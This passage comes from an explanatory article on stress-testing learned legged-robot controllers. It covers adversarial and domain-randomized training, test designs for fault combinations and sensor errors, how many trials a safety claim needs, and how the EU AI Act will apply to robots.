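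During an ordinary indoor walk, the robot's estimated orientation was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible". Their measurement suggests that the errors in the attack were realistic in size, but the attacker also adjusted the errors and commands to the robot's every movement. Ordinary errors coincide with a bad command only by chance, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists but not how often a working robot would encounter it.

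### What retraining achieved

Shi and colleagues then continued training the strong controller, using the learned attacker instead of random disturbances 5 percent of the time. A higher share could have made the controller too cautious. A new attacker trained against the resulting controller could not topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot also handled a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress better than before. The extra training barely affected how accurately the robot followed speed commands, changing its average error by no more than 0.008 meters per second on any of four terrains.

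A controller that withstands one attacker may still fail against another. In the experiment with the simple controller, the team first allowed sideways pushes in only one direction and retrained the controller against them. A new attacker that could push both ways then toppled the robot from the side the controller hadn't been trained to handle. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their method finds every weakness.

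Domain randomization gave only partial protection. A controller trained under random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger learned pushes than one trained without random pushes, but it still fell under learned pushes within the same limit. In simulation, the same kind of attack also toppled a robot under model predictive control, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

### Humanoids and difficult terrain

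The gap in success rates between random and learned disturbances was just as large on a humanoid. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked controllers for the Unitree G1 in simulation. Their attacker could falsify sensor readings and disturb motor commands, but it was penalized for each step on which it interfered. A controller trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4 percent of runs under random disturbances and in none under the learned attack, although both kinds of disturbance had the same limits. After adversarial training, the success rates were 97.4 percent under random disturbances and 95.7 percent under the learned attack. The 95.7 percent figure may be too favorable, because the paper doesn't state whether the team trained a new attacker against the finished controller.

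In one simulated run, the attacker left the robot alone on flat ground and interfered only when it was about to climb stairs. Testers can likewise concentrate their pushes on such transitions.

On the real G1, the team compared the two controllers on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, with 20 trials on each and no artificial attack. The adversarially trained controller succeeded in 90 of the 100 trials and the other in 64. The gap was largest on stairs, at 17 successes to 9. On grass the score was 19 to 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

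A search can also vary the ground instead of the pushes. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, described each terrain with 64 numbers that set the position, size and shape of eight bumps or hollows. Their algorithm keeps the hardest terrain it finds for each combination of problems, such as stumbling, hard footfalls and drifting off course, so it can't keep returning the same failure. It runs the robot 20 times on each terrain with slightly different starting positions and favors terrains where the robot fails in the same way each time. After eight hours on two graphics cards, it had found 930 terrains for a simulated Cassie, and on 598 of them the robot's pelvis hit the ground at least once. One terrain showed that the robot always veered to one side on narrow platforms of a particular width,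 which a tester who built a few platforms by hand could easily have missed.

### Tests for each approach

Every controller should first pass a fixed test that gets harder in steps, so that builders can compare versions. For example, the humanoid study *ADP* (2026) uses sudden pushes from four directions that change the robot's speed by 1.5 to 4.5 meters per second, in steps of 0.5. The harder levels are the most informative. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a controller without adversarial training succeeded in 12 percent of trials at the highest level of command noise.

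After that, the tests should target the assumption that each approach depends on. For an adversarially trained controller, this is that the adversary found the worst disturbance:

- Freeze the controller and train several new attackers against it from different random seeds. The old adversary is a weak test because the controller has practiced against it.
- Reward the attackers for the failure that matters, such as a fall, and not for a low score.
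- Move the point where the force acts. If training pushed the torso, push a foot or an arm. The tests in *HWC-Loco* (2025) apply random forces of up to 200 newtons to every link of a humanoid.
- Lower the attackers' limit until they stop succeeding. The smallest disturbance that still causes a failure is a better basis for comparing controllers than a pass or a fail.

An adaptive controller assumes that conditions change slowly and resemble those in training:

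- Change the load, friction or wind in a single step, and repeat this at different moments of the robot's stride.
- Alternate between two conditions at the estimator's own time scale. If the estimate is half a second old, a gust that repeats every second is the critical case, because the correction then doubles it. Try many periods around that value, since the real delay may differ from the designed one.
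- Go beyond the training range. In *ADAPT* (2026), the researchers pulled a simulated humanoid's torso with up to 60 newtons after training with at most 40. Builders can continue until the controller fails, so that they know how much margin it has.

A controller that acts on a measured disturbance assumes that the reading is correct and on time:

- Freeze the reading and then change the disturbance. A frozen sensor is still right as long as the wind stays steady, so a test in steady wind would reveal nothing.
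- Delay the reading in small steps. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the correction should start to amplify regular gusts whose period is below 0.6 seconds.
- Add an error that jumps and one that grows slowly. In simulated attacks on a humanoid, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a sensor error that stayed below the threshold of the check meant to catch it.
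- Cut the signal and check what the network receives instead. If the software substitutes a zero, the network will respond as if the air were still. The tests in *SafeMind* (2026) include a loss of perception for 0.3 seconds.

If engineers used recordings of the disturbance only in training, the finished machine has no disturbance sensor that could fail. In that case, they should test the controller on recordings from another season, site or group of customers.

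### Letting faults coincide

A machine can withstand each fault separately but fail when two occur together, as the strong ANYmal controller did. The clipped controller on the one-line system has the same weakness. With either a stuck wind sensor or a worn motor, the drone stays within its safe limit of 0.6 meters, but with both faults it can drift 0.7 meters.

Six possible faults form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and the timing of each fault also matters. This leaves too many combinations to test by hand, so builders can let an attacker choose which faults to trigger and when, penalizing it for each one. The test should include the safety filter and the fallback controller, because a gust during the switch between controllers may be worse than one before or after it.

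### How many trials are enough

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives such a clean series a 5 percent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

and statisticians call it the 95 percent upper confidence bound. The approximation 3/n is good except for very small n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
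|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

For instance, the robot in *SafeMind* had no failures in 200 simulated pushes of 50 newtons. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of one push in 67.

If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 percent. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new controller and must restart the count. Testing several controllers also weakens the evidence from a pass. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 14 such controllers, there is about an even chance that at least one passes, so an assessor needs to know about all 14.

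The length of a trial matters too. If each trial lasts 20 seconds, a failure rate just under 1 percent allows almost two falls per hour. For a machine that runs continuously, falls per hour is a better measure than failures per trial. Showing that the rate is below one fall per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a fall.

Comparing two controllers can take even more trials than testing one. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers need about 356 trials per controller to distinguish a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one. Percentages therefore mean little without trial counts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one controller succeeded at a robot task in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Under the paper's assumption that all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the first controller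 has a nearly 90 percent probability of being better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that probability would exceed 99.9 percent.

### When the formula does not apply

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose a team flies a drone ten times a day for 30 days, and the outcome depends only on that day's wind. The 300 flights then provide only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Spreading the trials over more days, sites and machines gives stronger evidence than adding flights on the same afternoon.

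The test conditions must also match those the machine will face in use. Suppose a robot never falls on dry floors but falls in 20 percent of trials on wet ones, and 5 percent of the floors it works on are wet. Its failure rate in use is 1 percent, but it will pass every trial in a dry hall. Testers can use field records of floors, loads and wind to choose test conditions in the right proportions.

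An attacker violates this second assumption on purpose, so adversarial tests don't yield a failure rate. A robot could fall in every trial under a learned attack whether the disturbance occurs once a day or once in a thousand years. To estimate the risk, engineers need field data on how often similar disturbances occur. Even a search for the most likely failure gives the probability of only one disturbance sequence, whereas the failure rate is the total probability of all sequences that cause a failure. Builders therefore need random trials to estimate how often the machine fails, in addition to attacks that find its weaknesses.

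### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys. It is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, none of which applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under certain other EU safety laws. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, so builders who prepare now have to choose and justify their own tests.

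Article 15 will not apply directly to most robots, because the regulation removes machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's own requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can show compliance by following the standards written for the AI Act.

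Whether a controller counts as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". The new definition covers components meant to reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure endangers them. AI that only improves performance or convenience is generally excluded, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that keeps a heavy humanoid robot upright near people would probably meet the definition, even if its developer says its only purpose is to make the robot walk faster.

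The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its requirements apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Developers who retrain a network every few months should therefore ask early whether new weights count as a significant change.

In civil aviation, the European Union leaves the existing authorities and certification procedures in place. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, so the requirements will reach builders through those rules. ASTM's F3269 on run-time assurance already gives more concrete advice, but it is an industry standard, not a law.

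### Questions for a developer

An assessor can ask the following questions about any learned controller, whichever approach its developer chose:

1. What is the largest disturbance for which you claim safety, and which field data support that bound?
2. Which assumption would endanger people if it were wrong, and how did you test it?
3. Did you train new attackers against the exact version you will ship, including its safety filter? What did you reward them for, and what could they change?
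4. What is the smallest disturbance that made the machine fail, and how often does something similar occur in use?
5. How many trials did you run, how long was each one, and how many failed? Did you leave any out?
6. How many machines, days and sites do the trials cover, and how many of the trials took place on real hardware?
7. How many earlier versions failed the same tests?
8. What does the machine do if its sensor freezes just before the wind changes, and which other faults did you combine?
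9. In which conditions must the operator not use the machine, and how will anyone notice that it has entered them?
10. Which of these tests will you repeat after you retrain the network or replace a motor or a sensor?
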